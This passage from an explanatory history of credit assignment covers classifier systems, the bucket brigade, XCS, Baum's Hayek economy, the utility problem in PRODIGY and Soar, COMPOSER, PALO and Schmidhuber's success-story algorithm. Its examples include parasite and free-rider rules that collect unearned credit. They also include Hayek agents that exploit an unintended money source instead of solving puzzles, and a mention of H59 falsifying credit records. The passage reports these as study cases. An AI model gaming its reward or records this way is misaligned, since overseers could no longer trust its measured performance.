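where *s* is the rule's *strength*, its running balance of credit, and *c* is a constant such as 1/8. The factor *r* is the rule's specificity. Holland defined it as the number of positions that are not "don't care", and dividing that number by the length of the condition keeps it between 0 and 1. With a strength of 200 and *c* at 1/8, the rule 1#0# bids 12.5 and the rule 1101 bids 25. Holland reasoned that a rule that requires more information is more likely to be relevant, other things being equal.

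The strength of a rule that acts then changes as follows:

new strength = old strength − bid + payments from later rules + payoff

The rule's *suppliers*, the rules that posted the messages it matched, share its bid equally. At the next step the rule may be a supplier and receive a share of another rule's bid. A payoff comes from outside the system, and all the rules active at that moment share it equally. The payoff is a grounded performance signal, and strength is an internal rating. Each transfer involves only two neighboring steps, so the system doesn't need a long record of which rules acted when.

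A classifier system also modifies itself by creating and deleting rules. *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS* (Cliff and Ross, 1995) describes how this works in ZCS, a simplified classifier system designed by Stewart Wilson. Its *genetic algorithm*, a search method modeled on natural selection, picks two parent rules at random, with probability proportional to their strength. It copies them, sometimes changes a symbol, and sometimes swaps the ends of the two copies. For example, swapping the last two symbols of 11## and #001 produces 1101 and #0##. Each parent gives half its strength to its copy. To make room, the system deletes two rules, and weaker rules are more likely to be deleted.

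ZCS also taxes rules that matched the situation but favored a different action from the one chosen. These rules lose a small fraction of their strength, 10% in Cliff and Ross's experiments. The tax makes the system rely more on rules that are already strong. Because strength determines both which rules act and which ones multiply, a mistake in assigning credit affects the system's current behavior and the rules it will have later.

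### A three-rule chain

A chain of three rules shows how credit moves. Rule 1 posts a message that triggers rule 2, rule 2 triggers rule 3, and rule 3 brings a payoff of 100. Every rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids 10% of its strength, and there are no taxes. Rule 1 responds to a message from the sensors, so its bid leaves the system.

On the first run, each rule gives up its bid of 10. Rules 1 and 2 get 10 back from the rule that follows, so their strengths stay at 100. Rule 3 receives the payoff, which raises its strength to 190. On the second run, rule 3 bids 19, so rule 2 gives up 10, receives 19 and rises to 109. On the third run, rule 2 bids 10.9, and rule 1 rises for the first time, to 100.9.

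| Runs completed | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| 3 | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |
| 10 | 163 | 338 | 686 |
| 50 | 899 | 970 | 995 |
| 100 | 998 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A rule's strength stops changing when its bid equals its income. Rule 3 receives 100 per run and bids 10% of its strength, so its strength settles at 1,000. Its bid is then 100, which is rule 2's income, so rule 2 also settles at 1,000. By the same reasoning, so does rule 1. All three rules end with equal strength, even though only rule 3 ever received a payoff.

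The rules cannot create this credit by passing it to each other. The first run raises their total strength by 90, from 300 to 390, because the payoff adds 100 and rule 1 gives up 10. If the payoffs stopped, rule 3 would lose 10% of its strength on every run, and the other two rules would then weaken too. Two rules that only triggered each other could pass credit back and forth indefinitely without increasing their combined strength.

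### Bids as predictions

The bucket brigade is closely related to temporal-difference learning. Since each bid in the example is 10% of the rule's strength, multiplying the strength formula by 0.1 gives

new bid = old bid + 0.1 × (payoff + next rule's bid − old bid)

The expression in parentheses is the difference between the rule's bid and what it received. If the bid is a prediction of the payoff to come, this difference is the prediction error, and each update corrects a tenth of it. Rule 2's bid of 10 becomes 10.9 on the second run because the next rule bids 19. The formula is the basic update rule of temporal-difference learning, without discounting later rewards. Unlike Samuel's method, it includes the outside reward.

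Several classifier-system researchers noticed the connection. In *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, Liepins et al. (1989) questioned whether the bucket brigade was adequate and tested a hybrid that improved performance on simple mazes. They tentatively suggested that the hybrid resembled one of Sutton's methods. According to Cliff and Ross, Wilson showed that learning in ZCS is very similar to Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that predicts the value of each action in each situation. A later LessWrong post, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, extends the comparison to markets in general and argues that prices play the same role as the predicted values in such methods.

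Q-learning in its simplest form keeps a separate prediction for every combination of situation and action, but a classifier has one strength for all the situations it matches. A classifier may also share its income with other rules, and the genetic algorithm can replace it. Proofs that temporal-difference predictions approach their correct values therefore do not automatically apply to classifier systems.

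### Long chains

The example shows how slowly credit reaches the start of a chain. Holland acknowledged that it takes about *n* repetitions for any credit to reach a rule *n* steps before the payoff. The first increase in strength also shrinks tenfold with each step back, from 90 for rule 3 to 9 for rule 2 and 0.9 for rule 1. In a chain of ten rules, the last rule's strength gets halfway from 100 to 1,000 in 7 runs, but the first rule's takes nearly 100 runs. Larger bids would speed this up, but each rule's strength would then depend on only the last few amounts it received and would be more vulnerable to luck.

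The genetic algorithm runs before the strengths settle. After ten runs of the three-rule chain, rule 3 has a strength of 686 and rule 1 has 163. A system that breeds rules as ZCS does would be about four times as likely to pick rule 3 as a parent than rule 1, and about four times as likely to delete rule 1 than rule 3. But the chain can't start without rule 1, so rule 3 would stop receiving credit if rule 1 were deleted. Rules in a chain therefore compete for places in the population even though they depend on each other for credit.

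*Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) addressed this problem of long sequences of rules. Profit sharing, one alternative to the bucket brigade, adjusts every rule that has acted since the last payoff each time a new payoff arrives. In the example, all three rules would gain after a single run. But the system has to record which rules acted, and it also rewards any useless rules among them.

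Holland's own answer was to use rules that stay active for a long time. His example is a plan for going home, whose details depend on where the car is parked and which errands remain. A general "going home" rule can stay active throughout the plan, so it is still active when the reward arrives and gains strength immediately. If the rule that starts the plan sends the "going home" rule a message, the starting rule will receive more strength in return the next time the plan begins. Credit therefore reaches the start of the plan in two runs, however many steps the plan has.

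This works if the general rule coordinates the plan's steps. But the system credits that rule for being active at the right moment, whether or not it helped.

### Free riders

Holland compared a rule that might collect credit it has not earned to a parasite. For example, a robot's rule for opening doors might respond to a message from another rule and the sight of a door. A helpful rule brings the robot to the door and posts the message, while a parasite posts the message without moving the robot.

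The bucket brigade handles this parasite well, because the parasite pays a bid every time it acts but earns nothing unless a door happens to be there. If the door-opening rule pays 100 and the parasite's message coincides with a door 5% of the time, the parasite earns 5 per use on average. With bids of 10% of its strength, that strength will drift down toward 50, where it will probably lose most auctions to better rules.

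Holland mentioned, but did not analyze, the case where the helpful supplier and the parasite are active at the same time. Each then gets 50 of the door-opening rule's bid of 100, and both will settle at a strength of 500. The system cannot tell them apart by their strengths, so the genetic algorithm will copy one as readily as the other.

The same thing can happen with payoffs from outside, and a rule can gain strength even if it reduces the payoff. Suppose one rule moves a robot to its charger, which earns a payoff of 100, but another rule turns on a lamp at the same moment and reduces the payoff to 80. The two rules split this equally and get 40 each, so the lamp rule settles at a strength of 400, although the robot would be better off without it. Agogino and Tumer's measure, which compares the result with and without a component, would give the lamp rule −20.

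In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) identify this as a basic fault in Holland's design. They call it a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals ruin a shared resource by each taking what they can. No rule clearly owns the reward, so any rule can profit by being active when it arrives. A free rider in a classifier system can therefore receive undeserved credit without violating the terms of the economy, unlike H59, which put a false entry in the records.

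### Over-general rules

A rule that matches many situations has a single strength to summarize how well it does in all of them. Holland thought general rules were still useful, because a *default rule* that is often wrong is better than no rule, and the system can add a more specific rule to handle the exceptions. He argued that where both rules match, the exception will usually win because its greater specificity gives it a higher bid. This also keeps the default rule from losing strength for mistakes it would have made.

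That argument holds when the rules have equal strength, but their strengths change. A rule's bid eventually matches its average income, whatever its specificity, because a less specific rule needs more strength to make the same bid. So in the long run the contest depends on what the two rules earn.

A hypothetical robot meets red and blue junctions equally often. Rule G is to turn left at every junction. Rule B is to turn right at blue junctions, which is always correct there.

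| Payoffs for the correct turn | Average income of G | Income of B | Winner at blue junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1,000, blue 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | B (correct) |
| Red 1,000, blue 200 | 500 | 200 | G (wrong) |

With equal payoffs, the exception takes over as Holland expected, at least at first. G then acts only at red junctions, where its income is 1,000, so its bid begins to catch up with B's. With unequal payoffs, G outbids B and is wrong at every blue junction, and the robot earns an average of 500 per junction instead of a possible 600. Breeding makes the problem worse. If G bids 10% of its strength and B, which is more specific, bids 20%, then G settles at a strength of 5,000 and B at no more than 1,000, so the genetic algorithm will choose G as a parent at least five times as often as B.

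Kovacs, in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, calls rules like G *strong over-general* rules and uses them to explain why strength-based systems do poorly even on some fairly simple tasks. He simplified the classifier system drastically to make the analysis manageable, so his conclusions are about which faults can occur, not how often they do. In *Strength or Accuracy?* he shows that strong over-general rules depend on biased rewards, meaning that correct actions earn larger rewards in some situations than in others. Of the table's first two rows, only the second has this bias.

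Making the payoffs equal doesn't help much when a task takes several steps. Kovacs showed that in any nontrivial multi-step task, the values of correct actions are biased even if there is only one reward. For example, ZCS multiplies the credit it passes back by 0.71 at each step. If food is worth 1,000, a correct move right next to it is worth 1,000, but a correct move nine steps earlier is worth only about 46. Suppose a rule is correct when it applies next to the food and earns nothing when it applies far away. It could be wrong nine times out of ten and still earn an average of 100, more than twice as much as a rule that is always correct at the distant location.

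Cliff and Ross ran into this problem with ZCS. They first rebuilt the system and confirmed Wilson's results for a simulated animal that looks for food on a grid with obstacles. The animal quickly learned nearly the shortest routes. They then tried environments that required longer sequences of moves, and ZCS became less stable as the sequences grew. Performance could collapse suddenly after the system had learned to do well. They blamed the genetic algorithm's greedy creation of new rules together with conflicting over-general rules, and suggested that choosing which rules to breed by their accuracy might help.

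By then, researchers had been disappointed with classifier systems for some time. *A Tale of Two Classifier Systems*, from 1988, reported that they worked well on moderately sized tasks but broke down on larger ones. Baum and Durdanovic cite a critical 1989 review by Wilson and David Goldberg for the claim that classifier systems had never succeeded in linking rules into chains that solved interesting problems. The bucket brigade may not have been the only cause, because the language in which the rules are written and the way the system creates new ones also limit what it can learn.

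### XCS and breeding by accuracy

Wilson's answer was XCS, a classifier system he introduced in 1995. It separates choosing actions from choosing which rules to breed, both of which had depended on strength. Each rule predicts the payoff that will follow its action, and XCS uses these predictions to decide what to do. It also tracks how far each rule's predictions tend to be from the actual payoff, and breeds the rules whose predictions are most accurate.

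In the junction example, rule G predicts 500 but receives either 1,000 or 0, so it is off by 500 every time. Rule B predicts 200 and is always right. A system that breeds rules by payoff favors G, whereas XCS favors B. XCS also favors a more specific version of G that turns left only at red junctions, because that rule accurately predicts 1,000.

XCS can even keep a rule that turns left at blue junctions and correctly predicts a payoff of 0, because it is useful to know that the action is a bad one. The internal rating that controls breeding now measures how accurately a rule predicts its payoff, instead of how large that payoff is. Each rule's accuracy can be checked separately against outside payoffs.

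Rules in XCS also no longer give up part of their own strength to reward earlier rules. In a sequence of actions, XCS moves each earlier prediction toward the immediate payoff plus a discounted prediction of later payoff, as Q-learning does. Two rules that recommend the same action in the same situation can therefore both predict the full payoff without lowering each other's predictions.

Later research on classifier systems mostly followed Wilson's approach, and Kovacs's analysis helps explain why. He found that XCS appears to adapt and generalize well where strength-based systems do not. But he also found that judging rules by accuracy has a weakness when payoffs vary more in some situations than in others.

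Suppose the correct turn at a blue junction earns a reward of 0 or 400 at random, averaging 200, while turning left always earns 80 there and 100 at a red junction. A rule that turns left everywhere predicts 90 and is off by only 10. The correct rule for blue junctions predicts 200 and is off by 200 every time. XCS would rate the over-general rule as much more accurate and might breed it in place of the correct one. The choice between strength and accuracy therefore depends partly on whether a task's rewards differ more in their averages or in their variability. Kovacs's result that multi-step tasks have biased values is a strong reason to prefer accuracy for those tasks.

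### Hayek and property rights

Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, kept the idea of an economy but changed its rules. Baum introduced it in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) and gave a fuller account in 1999. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed in 1987 that credit should be conserved and that agents should set their own bids, and Baum added strict ownership.

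In Hayek, the competing units are small programs called agents, each with a balance of money. One agent at a time owns the whole world, and only the owner can act on it. Baum and Durdanovic describe a version called Hayek3, in which each agent estimates how valuable the world would be after its actions and bids that amount, up to its total wealth. The highest bidder pays the current owner, acts, and collects any reward. It then sells the world to the winner of the next auction.

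For example, an agent might buy the world for 40, improve it, and sell it for 60. The next agent finishes the task, collects a reward of 100 and makes a profit of 40. An agent that does nothing useful can't take a share of that reward, because it would first have to buy the world. If it pays 60 and leaves the world in a worse state, the next bid may be only 30, and it loses 30. An owner can also keep the world by making the highest bid, which costs nothing because it pays itself.

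An agent with more than ten times a fixed starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy that sum, and takes a share of its profits. The system removes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital. It also charges a very small tax on each instruction an agent executes, so wasteful programs have to earn their computing time. Apart from this tax, every payment an agent makes goes to another agent, so new wealth can come only from the world. Baum and Durdanovic list Eurisko and Holland's classifier systems among programs that lack such property rights.

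ZCS shows how easily a system can break conservation unintentionally. When it passes credit back, it bases the amount on the strongest group of matching rules, even if it chose a different group to act. With Cliff and Ross's settings, a chosen group with a total strength of 100 would give up 20, but if the strongest group had a total of 500, the previous rules would receive 71. That amount makes sense as a prediction of what the best next action is worth, but it includes 51 units of credit that no rule gave up.

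### The blocks-world results

Baum tested Hayek on a version of *blocks world*, a standard puzzle for planning programs. Given four stacks of colored blocks, the program has to copy one stack, the template, onto a second by moving one block at a time, using the other two as working space. It gets a reward only if it announces that it has finished and the copy is correct. A template of 200 blocks in three colors has almost 10^100 possible color patterns.

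The earlier version could solve problems of any size, but only if it received extra rewards during training for each step that made progress. Hayek3 learned from the final reward alone, starting with tiny problems and moving on to larger ones as it improved.

| Method | Height of the template |
|---|---|
| Hayek3 with a built-in count of correct blocks | 100 blocks almost always; 200 blocks nearly 90% of the time in the best run |
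| Hayek3 without the count | About 50 blocks |
| Temporal-difference learning with a neural network, with the count | 8 blocks |
| Temporal-difference learning with a neural network, without the count | 4 blocks |
| Genetic programming and several other methods | 4 or 5 blocks |

The neural networks had an easier version of the task, because Baum and Durdanovic signaled to them when it was complete. In the largest problems, hundreds of Hayek's agents acted one after another, and credit still reached the first of them. The agents specialized, with a few removing incorrect blocks from the copy, about a thousand trying different ways of adding correct ones, and others signaling that the task was complete.

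The count of correct blocks made a great difference. Like Samuel's piece advantage, it was a measure of progress that a person supplied, and the agents based their bids on it. But it did not define success in Hayek, because an agent that bid too much because of a misleading count would lose money. Hayek3 also learned to compute the exact count itself after a small addition to its programming language, but these runs were perhaps 100 times slower, and after a week they reliably solved only 20-block problems.

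Control experiments suggest that the economic rules mattered. In one, Baum and Durdanovic chose each auction's winner at random, with a chance proportional to its bid, as researchers had recommended for simple classifier systems. An owner could then no longer be sure of keeping the world by outbidding everyone else, and these runs never got beyond six blocks, even with the count. When Baum and Durdanovic allowed money to appear from nowhere, the agents evolved to exploit its source instead of solving the puzzles. When money drained away too quickly, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random agents.

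This is good evidence that Hayek needed those rules, but weaker evidence that Holland's systems failed because they lacked them, since Hayek's agents were also far more complex than classifiers and each could carry out dozens of moves. Baum and Durdanovic also ran most of the competing methods themselves, and others might have got better results from them. Hayek3 did less well on other puzzles. With Rubik's cube, it made progress for a few days and then stalled after learning to unscramble about half of the cube.

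Property rights also do not guarantee that a good solution can survive. An agent goes broke unless the next bid, plus any reward, covers what it paid, so bids must rise on average along a chain. A person writing the same rules might give an urgent early step a very high bid to make sure it comes first. The program would work until that step went bankrupt. Holland's systems have the same limitation.

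### Paying for useful changes

Baum and Durdanovic also tried to assign credit for the changes themselves. They added agents that created or rewrote other agents and never acted on the world directly. An agent paid a tenth of its profit, plus a small fixed sum, to its creator, which passed a tenth of what it received to its own creator. Without the fixed sum, a profit of 1,000 would bring 100 to the creator, 10 to the creator's creator, and 1 to that agent's creator. An agent that was a modified version of an older one divided the payment between the agent that made the modification and those with a claim to the original code.

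A good creator can therefore earn money through its descendants even if it never improves performance directly. It can't profit by attaching its name to valuable work, as H59 did, because payments depend on which agents it created. But the shares are still a convention, since nothing in the economy measures whether a creator contributed a tenth of its descendants' success.

To test whether the creators had learned anything, Baum and Durdanovic ran a control in which each creator tried to make an agent, but the system discarded the result and substituted a random mutation. After a week, the version with working creators performed 30% to 50% better than the control. But searching other agents' code for patterns the creators could rewrite took so much computing time that the system did no better overall than the simpler one that relied on mutation alone.

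## Measuring whether learned rules pay for themselves, 1988–1996

Some of Hayek's agents made useful changes to other agents, but finding those changes took so much computing time that the system gained nothing overall. Researchers who built planning programs in the 1980s had faced a related problem. A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and it can learn rules that shorten later searches. Its running time is a grounded performance signal, available after every problem, but it was still hard to tell which learned rules were worth keeping.

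### Correct rules that slow a program down

PRODIGY, a planner developed at Carnegie Mellon University, chose at each step which branch of its search to extend, which goal to pursue, which action to use and which objects to apply it to. *Control rules* guided these choices by selecting, rejecting or preferring an option. For example, a rule might reject any plan to carry a box too heavy for the robot.

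Steven Minton's learning component, PRODIGY/EBL, produced such rules by *explanation-based learning*. It used a description of the task and the planner to prove why a choice had succeeded or failed, then kept only the conditions the proof depended on. If a plan failed because a red box was too heavy, the rule would include the weight but not the color. A rule produced this way is correct as long as the description is correct.

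A correct rule can still make a program slower, because the program has to check the rule's conditions even when the rule turns out not to apply. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, wrote that the cumulative benefits of using a rule must outweigh the cumulative cost of these checks. This trade-off became known as the *utility problem*. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, pointed out that most earlier systems of this kind did not evaluate the costs and benefits of what they learned. His own formula was

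utility = average savings × frequency of application − average match cost

where match cost is the time needed to check the rule's conditions. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds whenever it applies, applies at 2% of steps and takes 5 milliseconds to check. It saves an average of 4 milliseconds per step and costs 5, so the program loses 1 millisecond per step. Over 1,000 steps, the rule saves 4 seconds of searching and adds 5 seconds of checking. It would break even if it applied at 2.5% of steps or took 4 milliseconds to check.

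PRODIGY/EBL simplified its new rules to make them quicker to check, then monitored them as it solved more problems. It discarded a rule when the total time spent checking it exceeded the estimated time it saved. Zito-Wolf (1991), reviewing Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, reports that the program typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated.

Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. With the rules it kept, the program solved problems two to three times as fast as without learning, close to its speed with hand-written rules. Minton also examined what each stage of learning contributed, and Zito-Wolf concluded from the results that simplifying the rules and filtering them by utility were both critical. The program also depended on well-chosen training problems, which Minton arranged in order of increasing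 difficulty because simple problems usually led to more useful rules.

Limiting the time for each attempt can also change whether learning appears to help. Suppose learning raises the time for an easy problem from 200 to 300 seconds and cuts the time for a hard one from 3,000 to 1,200. The total falls from 3,200 to 1,500 seconds. But if researchers stop every attempt after 1,000 seconds, the hard problem counts as 1,000 seconds before and after learning, and the total appears to rise from 1,200 to 1,300.

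### Expensive chunks in Soar

A single rule can be slow enough to cancel the benefit of all the others. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, studied this in Soar, a problem-solving system intended to achieve general intelligence. When Soar could not determine its next step, it set a subgoal and worked out an answer. It then stored a rule, called a *chunk*, that produced the same answer directly whenever the relevant facts were present. Soar could not delete or change chunks after adding them, even bad ones.

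Chunking reduced the number of actions in all eight tasks that Tambe and colleagues measured, but in four of them the time per action grew so much that Soar ran no faster or became slower. The table shows those four tasks and two of the others.

| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times | About 25 times | 4 times slower |
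| Two queens | 3 | 5.2 times | About 16 times | 3 times slower |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 times | About 16 times | 1.2 times slower |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times | About 7 times | About the same |
| Water jugs | 11 | 9.1 times | 1.7 times | 5 times faster |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10 times faster |

Just three chunks made the two-queens task three times slower, because the rules' conditions could partly match the facts in so many ways. The time Soar needs to check a rule is roughly proportional to the number of these partial matches. If a rule tests for a route of a given length on a map where every point leads to three others, there are 9 routes with two steps and 59,049 with ten. Soar may have to follow all of them each time it checks the rule.

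The remedy was to restrict the language for describing tasks to Soar, so that it could form only chunks that took little computation to check. This limited the computation each chunk required, with no need to estimate its benefit, but programmers had to describe some tasks less conveniently. Tambe and colleagues also noted that chunks that were slow to check were uncommon. Of the several dozen tasks in Soar's history, only the four in the table had this problem.

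Rules that are each quick to check can still slow a program down when there are many of them. If each rule takes a tenth of a millisecond to check, 1,000 rules add 100 milliseconds to every step. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, a later paper, treats this "average growth effect" as a separate part of the utility problem.

### Rules that help alone and hurt together

A program can time how long it takes to check a rule, but it has to estimate the time the rule saves because it cannot time a search that didn't happen. Gratch and DeJong (1992) report in *COMPOSER* that PRODIGY/EBL estimated a rule's savings from a single example and credited the rule with that amount every time it applied. The program's total running time was measured directly, but each rule's share of it was the program's own estimate.

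An unusual first example could therefore permanently distort a rule's rating. Suppose a rule applies at 2% of steps, takes 3 milliseconds to check at every step, and saves 200 milliseconds in the first example but 100 on average. The program estimates savings of 4 milliseconds per step and subtracts the checking time to get a utility of +1. The true savings are 2 milliseconds per step, so the true utility is −1.

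PRODIGY/EBL also rated each rule as if the others did not affect it. But two rules may steer the planner away from the same dead end, in which case the second saves nothing that the first has not already saved. In this hypothetical example, all times are in milliseconds per step:

| Rules in use | Search time saved | Checking time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P only | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Q only | 10 | 6 | 4 |
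| P and Q | 10 | 12 | −2 |

The gain from one rule depends on whether the other is already there, as with the game player's changes A and B when either was enough. If the program credits both rules with the full 10 milliseconds, it keeps both and runs more slowly than before learning. If it splits the credit equally, each rule seems to save 5 milliseconds and add 6, so the program may discard both and lose the 4 milliseconds it would have gained by keeping one. Zito-Wolf noted a similar danger in PRODIGY/EBL, where poor rules could reduce the savings credited to good ones and lead the program to misjudge them.

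Gratch and DeJong reported that PRODIGY/EBL could learn rules that made the planner up to ten times slower than it was without learning, because the system relied on single examples and ignored interactions between rules.

### COMPOSER

Their own system, COMPOSER, generated rules the same way as PRODIGY/EBL but chose which ones to keep differently. It added one rule at a time, and judged each by how much it would improve a planner that already had the previously adopted rules.

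The most direct way to measure a candidate rule's net benefit would be to solve every training problem with and without it. With 30 candidates, that would mean solving each problem 31 times. COMPOSER solved each problem only once, checking the candidates' conditions during the search and recording what they would have done without acting on them. Afterwards, for each candidate, it added up the time spent on the parts of the search that the rule would have avoided and subtracted the time spent checking the rule. The candidates could not distort one another's results because none of them had affected the search.

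This works for rules that remove options, because everything the planner would do with the rule is already in the recorded search. A preference rule may send the planner down a path it never explored, and the record does not show how long that path would have taken. COMPOSER therefore could not evaluate preference rules in general.

One problem is not enough to judge a rule, so COMPOSER averaged the gains over a series of problems and tested after each one whether it had enough evidence. This is called a *sequential test*, because the number of observations is not fixed in advance. COMPOSER reached a decision when

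n > a² × variance of the gains / (average gain)²

where *n* is the number of problems so far and *a* depends on the required confidence. For 90% confidence, *a* is about 1.64. Suppose a rule saves an average of 1 second per problem, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. COMPOSER needs about 25 problems to accept it. With a standard deviation of 6 seconds, it needs about 98.

If several rules passed the test at the same time, COMPOSER adopted the one with the largest average gain. It then discarded the statistics for every remaining candidate, because they had been measured on the planner without the new rule. In the example above, P and Q would both look good at first. After adopting P, COMPOSER would collect new figures for Q, find that Q saved no time and added 6 milliseconds per step, and reject it.

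COMPOSER guarantees that each rule it adopts has approximately the user's chosen probability of improving the planner's average speed. The guarantee assumes that the training problems are a random sample from the same fixed population as future problems. It applies to each candidate rule separately. Gratch and DeJong acknowledged that testing many candidates could raise the overall error, but wrote that this had not been a significant problem in practice.

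### PALO

Russell Greiner's PALO, short for "probably approximately locally optimal", offered a stronger guarantee. In *A Statistical Approach to Solving the EBL Utility Problem*, Greiner and Jurisica let the user choose two small numbers, ε and δ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, PALO produces a program that is approximately a *local optimum*, meaning that no single available change would improve its expected performance by more than ε. For example, if ε is 0.5 seconds per problem and δ is 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that no single available change would save more than half a second per problem on average.

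In the version that Gratch and DeJong tested, PALO accepted a rule when its total gain over *n* problems was greater than

λ × √(2n × ln(Cs²π² / 3δ))

Here λ is the most the rule could gain on any one problem, *C* is the largest number of candidates, and *s* is one more than the number of rules already adopted. The threshold rises with *C* and *s*, which keeps the chance of error over the whole series of changes within the limit. A helpful rule eventually passes the threshold because its total gain grows in proportion to *n*, while the threshold grows only with the square root of *n*.

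But this can take a long time. In one of their test domains, Gratch and DeJong set λ to 15 seconds, *C* to 30 and the confidence to 90%. With those settings, PALO needs about 3,100 problems to accept its first rule if the rule saves an average of 1 second per problem. COMPOSER would need about 25 if the standard deviation were 3 seconds. PALO needs more because its test allows for the worst case that λ permits, whereas COMPOSER's test uses the variation observed so far.

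PALO's guarantee also requires a reliable value for λ and problems drawn from the population that the program will face later. Even then, PALO may still miss the best possible program. If two rules help only in combination, each fails the test by itself, so a program that adds one rule at a time never adopts them.

### Comparisons with the earlier filters

Gratch and DeJong compared these tests with three earlier ways of choosing rules. The first was PRODIGY/EBL's utility filter. The second came from Oren Etzioni, who had proposed that rules would always help if their explanations were *nonrecursive*, meaning that the proof of a fact never relied on another fact of the same kind. The third combined the two, checking first whether the explanation was nonrecursive and then whether the rule had saved more time than it used. All the systems generated rules by the same method, so differences in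 the results came from how they chose which rules to keep.

Each system trained on 100 problems and then solved 100 others from the same population. The researchers repeated this eight times with different problems. COMPOSER produced the fastest planner in all three test domains. The nonrecursive filter on its own produced the slowest.

The largest difference was in the BIN-WORLD domain, where no learned rule seemed to help. COMPOSER adopted none, and the planner solved the 100 test problems in 346 seconds, the same as without learning. With the three earlier filters, it took between 6,020 and 6,305 seconds, or about 17 to 18 times as long. Most of the slowdown came from one nonrecursive rule that took very long to check. The utility filter kept this rule, but COMPOSER soon discarded it.

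This is good evidence that a careful test can prevent serious damage, but weaker evidence of how often the older filters failed, because researchers had already found that PRODIGY/EBL learned harmful rules in two of the three domains. COMPOSER's planner was also the fastest in the third, the robot domain from Minton's own experiments.

PALO adopted no rules within 100 training problems, so Gratch and DeJong let it run until it had adopted one rule or processed 10,000 problems. In the AB-WORLD domain, the planner with PALO's one rule eventually outperformed COMPOSER's. They explained that PALO favors the rule with the largest gain, while COMPOSER may accept a smaller gain first if it varies less. A rule that saves 1 second with a standard deviation of 3 passes COMPOSER's test after about 25 problems, while one that saves 4 seconds with a standard deviation of 24 needs about 98. By then, COMPOSER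 has already adopted the smaller improvement and discarded its statistics for the larger one.

Neither method weighed the benefit of learning against the time it took. If a program spends 10,000 extra seconds finding a rule that saves 1 second per problem, it recovers that time only after 10,000 more problems. Gratch and DeJong planned to use decision theory to balance the benefit against the learning time. Schmidhuber's success-story criterion, developed a few years later, includes the time spent on learning.

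### Value other than speed on familiar problems

The statistical guarantees no longer apply if the mix of problems changes. Greiner and Jurisica stressed that a change can improve performance on one set of problems and reduce it on another. Suppose a rule saves 20 seconds on problems with locked doors and adds 2 seconds to all others. If 20% of the training problems have locked doors, the rule saves an average of 2.4 seconds per problem. If that share later falls to 5%, the rule adds an average of 0.9 seconds. Training on more problems from the old mix would only strengthen the program's evidence for the rule.

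Running time also doesn't measure the quality of the answer. Tambe and Rosenbloom, in *On the Masking Effect*, describe how a learned rule can supply a solution so readily that the program misses a better one it would have found without the rule. For example, a test based only on planning time would accept a rule that cuts route planning from 10 seconds to 1, even if the rule returns a 12-kilometer route where the original search would have found one of 8 kilometers.

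A different score can correct this if someone can specify how to value a good answer. *Learning Effective Performance Systems* applies Greiner's method to accuracy and completeness as well as speed. For routes, the score might add a penalty for each kilometer. But the relative weight of kilometers and seconds has to come from outside the program, and the method still needs a score for each problem and a sample of problems like those the program will face later.

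That requirement is hard to meet for a program like AM, which had no set of problems to solve. When AM created the concept of primes, it used time and memory, and any benefit would come from later discoveries. Explanation-based learning avoided this difficulty because, as Zito-Wolf pointed out, it could learn only what its existing theory already implied. Its rules could only help the planner reach answers sooner.

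COMPOSER's test also gave a rule no credit for its effect on later learning. A control rule changes the planner's searches, and COMPOSER generated new rules from records of those searches. A rule that saved no time itself would fail the test even if it led to a very good rule later.

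## Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, 1994–1997

Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, designed a test that credits a change for later improvements it helps the program find, which COMPOSER's test does not do. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1995), revised from a November 1994 report, describes a program that modifies itself and keeps each change only while reward has come in faster since the change than before it. He and his colleagues later called this test the *success-story algorithm*.

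### One life without resets

Most learning programs practice on repeated trials that start from the same conditions. Schmidhuber assumed that a program runs only once, from time 0 until an end it may not know in advance, and that nobody resets the world during the run. The program receives rewards from time to time and tries to collect as much as possible before the end. It can't rerun the same period with a particular change left out.

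The program's *policy* is a set of probabilities for choosing its next instruction. Some instructions act on the world, some do arithmetic, and some change these probabilities. The program uses the same policy to choose these self-modifying instructions, so changing the policy can also change how the program learns, by making later changes more likely, less likely or different in kind.

If the program spends 500 steps working out a change, those steps count in its average reward, just like steps spent on the task itself.

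### The stack and the criterion

Before the program changes part of its policy, it saves the old version on a *stack*, a list that it adds to and removes from only at the top. It also records the time and the total reward so far. Changes made close together can share one record. At later *checkpoints* the program calculates, for each change still on the stack,

rate since the change = (total reward now − total reward then) / (time now − time then)

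The *success-story criterion* requires the reward rate since each surviving change to be higher than the rate since the previous surviving change. The rate since the oldest surviving change must be higher than the average since the program started. If the latest change fails, the program restores the old version from the stack and tests the next most recent change in the same way.

Suppose a program has collected a total reward of 100 by time 1,000. It changed itself at time 400, when its total was 30, and at time 800, when its total was 78.

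| Starting point | Reward since then | Time since then | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the program's life | 100 | 1,000 | 0.100 |
| Change at time 400 | 70 | 600 | 0.117 |
| Change at time 800 | 22 | 200 | 0.110 |

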